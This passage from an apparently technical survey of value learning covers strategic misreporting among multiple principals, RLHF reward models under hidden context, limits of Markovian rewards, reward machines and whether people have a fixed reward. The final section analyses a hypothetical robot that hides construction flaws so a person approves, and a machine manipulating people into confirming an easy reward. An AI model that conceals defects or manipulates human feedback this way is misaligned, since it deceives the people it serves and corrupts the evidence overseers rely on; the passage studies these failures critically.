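A reviewer of the paper for the 2018 NIPS conference doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fairer policy to a Pareto optimal one that favours someone else. The reviewer also thought people might be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough. Critch acknowledges that Pareto optimality isn't enough for a satisfactory agreement. He assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob had seen something that Alice hadn't, she might want to learn from him instead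 of betting against him.

Another NIPS reviewer suggested that the rule discourages cheating, because principals gain by supplying a model that predicts well. Critch is less optimistic and lists honest reporting as an open problem. The cake example supports him. If Alice claims to consider red and green equally likely, her weight is 0.83 after red and 0.36 after green. She then gets the whole cake after red and half after green. By her real beliefs, this is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, more than the 27 she expects if she is honest.

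### When people have a reason to mislead

A person in an ordinary assistance game has no reason to mislead the robot, because they share a reward function. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people. The robot has to infer each person's utility and tries to maximise the sum, but each person cares only about their own.

Even honest people are harder to serve in a group. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, give a numerical example that we can apply to two housemates ordering a takeaway:

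| | Curry | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| First housemate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Second housemate | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When a robot chooses a meal for one person, finding that person's favourite is enough. Suppose instead that it must choose a meal for two people to share. One likes curry best and the other likes sushi best, but pizza is the best joint choice. A robot that has only observed them ordering for themselves has no record of either choosing pizza.

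The housemates may also deliberately mislead the robot. Both papers apply a result that Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s. Suppose that people care only about what the robot does afterwards, and that each person has a way of acting that is best for them whatever the others do. Then the robot's rule must allow only two possible outcomes, let one person decide, or choose at random between rules of these kinds.

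Feature matching is especially easy to exploit. A robot that applies maximum entropy IRL to everyone's demonstrations together tries to match their average features. Suppose Alice wants the heating at 19 degrees and Bob wants it at 22, and the robot sets it to the average of their choices. If both are honest, the robot sets it to 20.5. But if Bob sets the dial to 25, the average is 22, which is what he wants.

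Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find a misleading demonstration of this kind, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent people from misleading the robot. In their tests on a grid, one person did best by being honest when the other had similar tastes, but gained by misleading the robot when the other wanted something quite different.

Alice can exaggerate too. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when everyone does this and a machine averages their reports. In a pure equilibrium, each person makes a definite report and nobody can gain by changing only their own. In every such equilibrium, everyone except possibly one person exaggerates as far as they can. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, Alice chooses 10, Bob chooses 30 and the robot sets the heating to 20. The robot has learned that Bob wants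 the room warmer than Alice does, but not what temperature either of them likes.

Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is to learn from actions that have real consequences for the people who take them. Suppose three coworkers vote on where the robot will order lunch tomorrow. One of them values the three restaurants at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which the robot breaks at random, so she gets 0.33 on average. She does better by voting for the second restaurant, which then wins and gives her 0.4.

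Suppose that each vote also determines what that person eats today. Voting honestly is then worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With this change, in votes with three people and three options, someone has a reason to vote strategically for a ninth of the possible preferences, down from a third. No one gains by lying if the immediate consequences matter enough.

Fickinger and colleagues apply this to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than 24 hours, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments would have had consequences for the people making them. But this remedy is weaker when the robot will act on what it learns more often, because people can then accept the consequences of one demonstration to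 secure many later benefits.

Even when misleading choices would leave people worse off, their choices reveal only what each person likes best. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose a robot that carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it. An impatient person then picks their favourite first, their second favourite next and so on, which reveals their whole ranking. With M options, the ratio of the best possible total utility to the robot's average total grows no faster than √(M log M). This worst-case limit applies to a simple setting where each person knows exactly what every option is worth to them.

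### One reward for a mixed population

Developers who use RLHF usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one reward model to all the comparisons. The standard method assumes they come from a single person who follows the Boltzmann formula, so it treats disagreement between people as one person's random errors. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how this affects the learned reward.

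They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the reward model. It might be who is answering, what instructions they had, or their mood that day. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which makes things slightly better for the majority and much worse for students who need the money.

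Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the learned reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to an option drawn at random. The result assumes unlimited data in which every pair of options appears equally often. In the best-fitting model, each option's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its observed win rates, so an option that wins more often must get a higher reward.

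A win counts the same however much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show the effect with three options:

| Option | Value to each person | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The people who get only 1 from B also get nothing from A. So 60 per cent of people prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 90 per cent prefer B to C. If we count a comparison of an option with itself as half a win, A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57 and B's is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. Adding C therefore makes the learned reward higher for B than for A, although A has more than twice B's average value and a majority prefers A to each alternative.

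The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If everyone who likes A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.40 and A would win. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a standard that would rule this out, under which nobody can expect to get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. A weaker version allows a small gain from misreporting.

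The Borda count does rank options by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently. But no method that uses only comparisons can always identify the option with the highest average value. Suppose that option X is worth 0 to everyone, while half of the people value Y at 3 and half at −1. Y is better on average. If the values for Y were 1 and −3 instead, X would be better, but every comparison would come out the same way.

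The 2025 paper *Distortion of AI Alignment* measures how much this kind of ambiguity can reduce average utility. It defines distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a training method achieves. In the three-option example, distortion is 6/2.8, or about 2.1. The paper assumes that each person's answers are noisy, which gives much better worst-case guarantees than error-free answers would. As with a single Boltzmann-rational person, the error rate can indicate how much someone cares.

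If people could give numerical ratings on a common scale, ordinary regression would recover the average. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving full weight to strong preferences can also be dangerous, because it may cater to a small group with extreme views.

### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible values instead of a single score. In one version, option a has a mean μ_a and a standard deviation σ_a, and the model predicts that people will prefer a to b with probability

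Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version learns a probability for each of ten possible values. A wide range suggests that people disagree about an option or judge it by different standards, and it can remain wide even with unlimited data. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine such options themselves before they release a system.

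Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, but the reward model wasn't given the standard behind each label. In the original data, the standard could be inferred from the prompts, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard.

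The method detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers themselves explained 89 per cent of the variation in value when the model was trained only on helpfulness labels, 77 per cent when it was trained only on harmlessness labels, and 53 per cent when it was trained on both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one. The cautious versions used the bottom 1 per cent of each answer's range of scores.

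| Reward model | Labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

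The error rate fell because of cautious scoring, which penalises answers that score well by one standard and badly by the other. Learning a range did not reduce it by itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train chatbots on them.

Caution makes sense when low values represent serious harm, but it can be a poor way to settle ordinary differences in taste. In the three-option example, a robot that knew everyone's values and judged each option by its bottom 1 per cent would choose C, which has the lowest average value.

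## Can a Markovian reward express what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning can fail even when a person has stable aims, knows what they are and is the only person the machine serves. If no Markovian reward expresses those aims, every reward the learner can choose is wrong. Most researchers assume that a suitable reward exists. Richard Sutton stated this assumption in 2004 as the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the average total of a single number that the agent receives over time.

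### Matching socks

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for tasks that no Markovian reward can express. They considered three ways to describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy is worse
- an order over policies, such as "reaching the goal is best, standing still is worse and walking into the fire is worst"
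- an order over trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of steps

They proved that each type includes some tasks that no Markovian reward can express. The simplest case needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a robot lays out a sock for the left foot and then one for the right, and each can be red or blue. Its owner doesn't care about the colour as long as the socks match. The state records only which foot comes next.

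The acceptable policies are "red for both" and "blue for both". If both are optimal, then either colour is optimal for each foot. Any policy that takes an optimal action in every state is optimal, so a red sock on the left foot and a blue one on the right must be optimal too.

A reward also cannot make both matching pairs better than both mismatched ones, even if we let the matching pairs differ in value. Each foot adds its own reward, whatever is on the other foot, so the two matching pairs have the same combined value as the two mismatched pairs.

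In Abel and colleagues' own version, the agent must take different actions in the two states, which is the same problem with one state's actions relabelled. They showed that changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor doesn't help.

They also found an efficient way to test whether a suitable reward exists. Let ρ(s, a) be the average discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The policy's value is then

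Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions

so "this policy is better than that one" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming can find the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin ε. If no positive margin is possible, no suitable reward exists.

When the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Starting from any other unacceptable policy, we can reach an optimal one by improving one state at a time. This route has to pass through a neighbour, so the policy we started from can't be better than that neighbour. In the sock example, both mismatched pairs are neighbours, and the program needs

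V(red, red) = V(blue, blue) ≥ V(red, blue) + ε
V(red, red) = V(blue, blue) ≥ V(blue, red) + ε

Adding the two lines gives ε ≤ 0, because the matching and mismatched pairs have the same combined value.

The test runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes the list of policies or trajectories, which can be enormous. If the rewards may take only a limited number of values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard for orders over policies, so probably no efficient test exists.

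Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under almost all the conditions they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share tended to rise as the policies in a set differed more from one another. Random sets can't be used to estimate how often people's real aims are inexpressible, but aims like the sock owner's are common, such as taking turns or not telling a friend the same joke twice.

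Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that every deterministic policy is optimal under some Markovian reward. But machines rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

The argument for reward starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between gambles and has four axioms:

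- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

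A person's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the person ranks gambles by the average of some utility. If the gambles are over whole histories, the utility is assigned to whole histories too. Such a utility can represent the sock owner's preferences by giving a matching pair 1 and a mismatched pair 0. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that we can split this utility into a separate reward for each step.

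Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked what else a rational person's choices over time should satisfy. Pitis assumed that preferences about the future don't depend on the past, and added three axioms. What a policy would do in situations that can't arise makes no difference. The person's plans for tomorrow agree with what they will want tomorrow. And a policy's utility depends less and less on what happens in the distant future. These assumptions lead to a version of the Bellman equation:

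U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × average U(s′)

The discount Γ can vary with the state and action, and can exceed 1 as long as the distant future is discounted overall. The axioms don't justify the fixed γ of an ordinary MDP.

In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. Pitis assigns a value of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle one and 50 to staying on the high one, and also assigns values to several plans that involve jumping. If an MDP with a γ of 0.9 matches the values of the best plans, the value of staying on the high path is −30 and that of staying on the middle one is −20, which reverses their order. No other fixed γ avoids the reversal. An MDP with a fixed γ can always reproduce the optimal policy and its value, but it may rank the other policies wrongly.

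Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, showed that one extra axiom is enough. Suppose that A and B are two possible continuations, and that the same step t comes before either of them. The axiom requires that

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markovian reward, with a discount that may vary from step to step, reproduces them. They also provide a version of the theorem for the proof checker Lean.

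Because γ(t) is never negative, a shared first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. The sock owner breaks this rule by preferring a red right sock after a red left one and a blue right sock after a blue left one. This isn't irrational, so the fifth axiom is the natural one for a critic to reject.

Critics can also object to the original four axioms. Someone may have no view on whether justice matters more than mercy, which isn't the same as being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means ruling out such incomparable goals.

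Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can break independence. Suppose someone wants their robot to do as many jobs as possible while using at most 5 units of electricity a day on average:

| Plan | Jobs a day | Electricity | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 6 | No |
| C | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Coin toss between A and C | 0.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss between B and C | 1.5 | 5 | Yes |

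The person prefers A to B, but prefers the coin toss that includes B to the one that includes A.

Psychologists have found that people violate the axioms in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms describe people's goals, which can be rational even if people pursue them badly. On this view, the behavioural model used in inverse reinforcement learning has to account for the irrationality.

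### Trade-offs, risk and possibilities

Skalse and Abate studied three common types of aim and found that Markovian rewards can't express most aims of any of the three types.

The first type combines several objectives. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markovian reward can replace several only if a fixed weighted sum of them ranks policies the same way, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a parent has one treat a day to give to one of two children, and judges a policy by the lower of the two children's average totals. With a discount factor of 0.9, the treats are worth 10 in total. Giving them all to one child scores 0, and tossing a coin every day scores 5. Under a weighted sum, the coin's value is halfway between the values of the two policies that always favour the same child, so it can't beat both. Strict priorities among objectives have the same problem, including those that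 Nayebi proposed for machines that accept correction.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several Markovian rewards used together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the socks, one reward could give 1 for red on the left and −1 for red on the right, and the other could do the opposite. Both totals stay at zero or above only if the socks match. But Bowling and colleagues note that using several rewards in this way violates at least one of their axioms.

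The second type of aim involves risk aversion. Suppose someone values a total of x at √x and must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If they have nothing so far, the certain 5 is worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66, so they should take the 5. If they already have 100, the certain 5 gives them a total worth 10.25 and the gamble a total worth 10.27 on average, so they should gamble. The right choice depends on their earlier rewards, but a Markovian reward does not depend on those.

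Skalse and Abate proved that if two Markovian rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, their totals differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant, provided the discount factor γ is at least 0.5. So no Markovian reward can have totals that are the square roots of another's. There are exceptions if we consider only the trajectories that can occur in a particular environment, such as one where each state can be reached by only one path.

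The third type concerns what the machine could do, as in "always be able to return to the start". In the café example, the person might enjoy being in the café only if they can get home. If the bus company cancels the return service, the café's reward should fall, even though the state is still "café". Skalse and Abate proved that an ordinary reward can express such an aim in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in every environment. This weakens a main argument for inferring rewards, that they remain valid when the environment changes.

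Skalse and Abate conclude that most reward-learning algorithms use the wrong set of candidate rewards for people whose aims a Markovian reward cannot express. They leave open how much worse a machine would do by acting on the best Markovian approximation.

### Work today or tomorrow

Even aims that are Markovian separately may not be Markovian together. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who can either work or play each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives:

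| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person adds up the same totals tomorrow, they will decide to play for another day. They therefore always play, which is the worst of the four plans. Unlike the person who gives up on the gym, they discount each objective exponentially.

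Pitis proved that no general method of combining Markovian objectives with different discount factors can avoid this while meeting three conditions: the combined preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, plans stay consistent over time, and the combined objective is indifferent between two options whenever every individual objective is. The combined objective would need to have the same discount factor as each of its parts, which is impossible when those factors differ.

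Pitis solves this by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, he multiplies each objective's weight by its own discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing once more is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the person keeps to the plan. The state needs only one extra number for each objective, but the first day's preferences now determine all later ones.

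### Adding history to the state

The standard reply to these examples is that the state is missing information, and Pitis's solution is one case of this reply. If the state also records the colour of the left sock, the robot can receive a reward of 1 for completing a matching pair. This takes three states instead of two.

The same approach works for any preferences over histories that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change it makes to the history's utility:

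reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. If the state contains the whole history, they are Markovian.

A longer memory doesn't help people who violate the original four axioms. The parent who judges a policy by the worse-off child's average gives both unfair policies a score of 0, but gives a score of 5 to tossing a coin once to choose between them, which violates independence. If the parent instead wants the children to have received equal numbers of treats by the end, a record of past treats is enough.

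Adding history to the state also makes the number of states grow quickly. With two states and two actions, there are up to 4¹⁰ histories of ten mornings, or about a million. Pitis's 2019 paper groups histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about the future, but there can still be infinitely many groups. Sometimes a summary of the history is enough. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) adds only the total reward so far, which is also all the cautious gambler needs.

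The learner also needs more data if the state is the whole history, because no state can occur twice in the same run. The learner can't combine the person's choice on Monday with their choice on Friday, because the person made them in different states.

Adding memory to the state also makes the reward harder to identify. Under Cao and colleagues' formula, a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour leaves one number undetermined for every state. That means three undetermined numbers instead of two for the socks, and possibly a million for the café histories. A larger state also makes it harder to tell mistakes from wishes. If a coffee lover orders tea after three coffees, a model without memory treats the tea as a mistake. In a model with memory, the person may instead have wanted a change, and the learner would have to see many of their orders after three coffees to tell which it was.

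### Reward machines

Someone still has to decide which parts of the past to keep. With a reward machine, the learner can infer this choice. A reward machine has a small number of nodes, one of which is active at any time. When an event such as "coffee" or "office" occurs, the active node and the event determine the next node and the reward.

Suppose a robot has to bring coffee to an office without bumping into the decorations. A reward machine for this task starts in a "no coffee" node. The event "coffee" moves it to a second node, where the event "office" gives a reward of 1 and moves it to a final node. Reaching the office without coffee gives no reward, and hitting a decoration moves the machine to the final node without a reward.

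The reward is Markovian again if the state includes both the robot's location and the machine's active node. A grid with 100 squares and a three-node machine needs at most 300 states, however long the history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that, in a two-state environment, reward machines can express an ordering of policies that Markovian rewards can't. But *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out that ordinary reward machines can't represent noisy rewards, because each transition gives a fixed number.

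### Inferring the machine from behaviour

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) infers a reward machine from demonstrations alone. The learner is given a model of the environment and the event each location produces. It runs the recorded events through each candidate machine to find which node was active at each choice. It then calculates how likely the choices were under the Boltzmann formula, with the node as part of the state. The prior gives higher probability to simple machines, in which most events give no reward and leave the active node unchanged.

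With three nodes, three events and two possible rewards, there are 6⁹ machines, or about ten million. It is also unclear what the average of two machines would be, so the learner can't follow Ramachandran and Amir's recommendation to act on an average reward. Topper and colleagues look for the most probable machine instead. They start from a random one and repeatedly change some of its transitions and rewards. They keep changes that make the machine more probable, and sometimes keep changes that don't, so that the search doesn't get stuck. The changes become smaller as the search goes on.

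They tested the method on three grids. In the first, the robot had to reach a charger while avoiding lava, and had to dry off first if it got wet. The second was the coffee task. In the third, one machine made weak coffee, worth 1, and another made strong coffee, worth 2.

| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 runs of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 |
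| Coffee | 3 | 100 runs of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Two kinds of coffee | 4 | 300 runs of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 |

The learner could beat the expert because the simulated expert made random mistakes, while the learner planned perfectly for the reward it had inferred. These are good results, but Topper and colleagues told the learner the number of nodes and the possible reward values, and they kept the best of three searches for each task. They also tested the learner only on the grid where the expert had demonstrated the task, so a machine that does well there may still be wrong in ways that matter elsewhere.

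Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from an expert's behaviour. If the expert is in the same place after two different sequences of events but chooses actions with different probabilities, the sequences must have led to different nodes of the machine. Shehab and colleagues collect all such pairs and use a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different nodes. Standard IRL then fills in the rewards.

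They proved that sequences of up to |S| × u² events are long enough to learn a machine that reproduces the expert's behaviour after sequences of any length. Here |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes in the machine. Far shorter sequences may be enough. In one test, a robot patrolled four rooms in order on a grid of 16 squares. The formula gives a length of 256 for a four-node machine, but the method recovered the true structure from sequences of six events.

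A block-stacking task was more ambiguous. The robot had to build one arrangement and then another without passing through a forbidden one. Once it had succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affected its reward, so it acted at random in both cases. The learner could not tell from this later behaviour that success and failure led to different nodes. The true structure had four nodes, but more than 1,000 four-node structures fitted the behaviour, and so did one with three nodes.

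If the learner can see the rewards, its task is easier but can still take a lot of computation. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports tests on a 25-by-25 grid with 1,000 recorded runs. The full method took about seven minutes to find a two-node reward machine and a seven-state model of the environment's hidden part. Without one of its steps, it took seven and a half hours and produced a reward machine with 218 nodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) describes a method that learns the machine while the agent acts and receives rewards. The agent learned optimal policies in finite environments but not in infinite ones.

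All of this work on inferring reward machines from behaviour required someone to specify first which events matter. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement. Its learner receives only the sequence of states and the expert's choice probabilities, and has to work out which states count as the same event as well as how the nodes connect. The same formula gives a sufficient length for the sequences. To reduce the amount of data, the learner can also query how the expert would behave after particular longer sequences. It still needs a model of the environment, an upper limit on the number of nodes and the expert's exact choice probabilities. With a real person, it would have to estimate those probabilities from repeated observations of what they do after the same history.

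## Does a person have one fixed true reward at all?

A larger set of candidate rewards helps only if one of them is the right one. To say that a person has a reward function can mean three separate things:

- Predictive: some reward function, combined with a behavioural model, predicts what the person does.
- Psychological: something in the person's mind represents that reward and guides their choices.
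- Normative: the reward function says what a machine ought to do for the person.

Some smokers spend years trying to quit. A reward for each cigarette may predict their behaviour very well, and their brains may produce a signal that makes cigarettes attractive, but that doesn't mean a household robot should buy them cigarettes.

The predictive claim is the easiest to satisfy, since the soft Boltzmann model can fit almost any behaviour. Forecasting taxi routes requires only this claim. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) complain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI researchers shift between meanings of "reward". The word can mean what makes a state desirable in itself, a biological signal that helps an animal learn, the instrumental value that designers add through reward shaping, or a goal.

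CIRL needs the reward function to do more than predict behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give both players the person's reward, so success means only a high total under θ, which is the normative claim. The same θ also has to explain the person's behaviour, because the robot infers θ from what they do. The person sees θ from the first step and has to act as someone who knew it would, even if their brain doesn't store a number for every state. This is a weak version of the psychological claim.

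### Rewards that someone has to construct

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the paper on Occam's razor, objects in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that the model wrongly assumes that people know θ and that they are either perfectly rational or err in one specific way.

In Armstrong's view, a person has partial models of the world, with clear preferences inside each. The models work in familiar situations, but elsewhere they may conflict or give no answer. A single reward function exists only after someone has combined them.

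He illustrates the difference with a machine that asks a person what they really want. The person says money, and when the machine asks if they are sure, they say yes. If the machine assumes that the person knows θ, it starts maximising their money. If it assumes that they have only partial models, it keeps asking questions, such as whether they would still want the money if they couldn't buy anything with it and everyone despised them.

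How much the machine learns from a person's answers depends on whether it assumes the person knows θ. Suppose it considers it equally likely that the person wants money for its own sake or only for what it buys, and the person answers "money" twice. If the machine expects someone who knows θ to answer correctly 19 times in 20, and treats the two answers as independent, it becomes 99.7 per cent sure that the person wants money for its own sake. If it expects anyone thinking about everyday life to say "money", it stays at 50 per cent. Armstrong accepts that assuming a known θ is harmless in many circumstances, and expects disaster only when a machine pushes the assumption to extremes.

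*Learning meta preferences* lists conflicts that a constructed reward would have to settle. Young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old. Addicts may want to continue, although they would never have wanted to start. Some people want to keep their religious beliefs whatever they might learn. These conflicts may have solutions, but finding them in a principled way is hard if we only watch what people do.

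Findings in psychology partly support Armstrong. In the experiment with social security numbers, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay, so the procedure helped to create the prices it was supposed to measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Kahneman and Riis (2005) for the finding that people's stated preferences about an experience can vary with when they are asked. They also cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither preferred one option nor found the two equally good. These findings don't show that people construct all their preferences on the spot. Someone who has ordered coffee every day for years probably has that preference before ordering.

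When the question affects the answer, a robot that chooses its own questions can end up determining which reward it infers. Suppose a person choosing between two meals picks soup over curry, curry over pizza, and pizza over soup. When offered all three, they pick pizza half the time, curry a third of the time and soup a sixth. The robot believes that soup is worth 0 and that one of the other meals is worth 10 and the other 5, but it doesn't know which. Showing a third option carries a penalty of 1. The robot therefore offers only curry and pizza, sees the person pick curry, and concludes that curry is worth 10. If it had kept offering all three, it would have concluded that pizza was worth 10.

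In *Three anchorings*, Armstrong proposes using people's models of themselves and of one another, including their judgements about who is being irrational. Two people who always behaved identically could then have different preferences, because what happens inside their heads would count too.

### Improving on what people do

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano simplified the problem by giving the learner unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner only had to find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open.

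His argument starts from what the inferred reward is for. The usual rule that a more accurate model is better works when a machine only has to match an expert. But a perfectly accurate model of the coffee lover predicts tea 12 per cent of the time, and a machine that copied it would bring them tea that often. To do better, the machine needs a model of which choices were mistakes. That model determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine keeps and which it discards, and we can't use predictive accuracy to check whether it has separated them correctly.

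Christiano doubted that people are rational agents with some noise added. Evolution shaped the brain as a mess of interacting processes, and the most principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's values. He thought progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it. He accepted that a simple error model is good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but didn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

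Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a less arbitrary error model, called resource rationality, in which people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for instance, save the effort of planning. A learner that assumes this can give more weight to choices made after longer thought. This partly answers Christiano's challenge by giving a reason to call some behaviour a mistake. But it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said a learner would need, and it doesn't resolve the conflict when a person still holds two incompatible wishes after long thought.

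### When the machine can influence the evidence

Critics of CIRL discussed an example in 2016 that shows what can happen when the person's approval is the evidence. A robot builds houses, and the person approves each one or has it torn down. The robot builds a flawless house 80 per cent of the time. When a house has flaws, the robot can leave them visible or hide them, and if it hides them, the person always approves.

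An openly built house is worth 10 if the person approves it and 0 if they reject it, so building openly is worth 8 on average. If the robot hides the house's flaws, the house is still worth 0 if the person rejects it. If they approve it, it is worth −100 to someone who hates manipulation and 11 to someone who likes manipulation. The robot considers the two kinds of person equally likely.

In CIRL, the person knows what the robot has done and responds in the best way. Someone who hates manipulation would therefore reject the house, and the robot could build openly from then on. For three houses, the robot calculates:

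- build all three openly: 3 × 8 = 24
- hide any flaws in the first house, then continue or stop depending on the response: 0.5 × 33 + 0.5 × (0 + 8 + 8) = 24.5

The robot hides the flaws. The real person approves without noticing, so the robot becomes certain that they like manipulation and does the same with the other two houses. If the person hates manipulation, the total is −300.

The fault here is in the robot's model of how people behave. A robot with a correct model would know that people approve any house that looks sound, so it would learn nothing from their approval. It would value hiding flaws at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−100) = −44.5 per house, and would build openly. The example shows that a robot can corrupt its own evidence about θ if it is wrong about how people respond, but it doesn't show that θ is missing.

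Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, made the stronger objection that a machine able to predict and manipulate people could make them confirm whichever reward is easiest to maximise. The commenter jessicata replied that CIRL treats the reward parameter θ as a historical fact, which the machine cannot alter. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. Taking it is worth 5 if they do and −5 if they don't, and they report their taste correctly 80 per cent of the time. Giving them heroin then has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1. The machine has no reason to do so, because it expects to learn just as much by asking without giving the drug, and wrongly expects that after a dose they would probably still say they disliked it.

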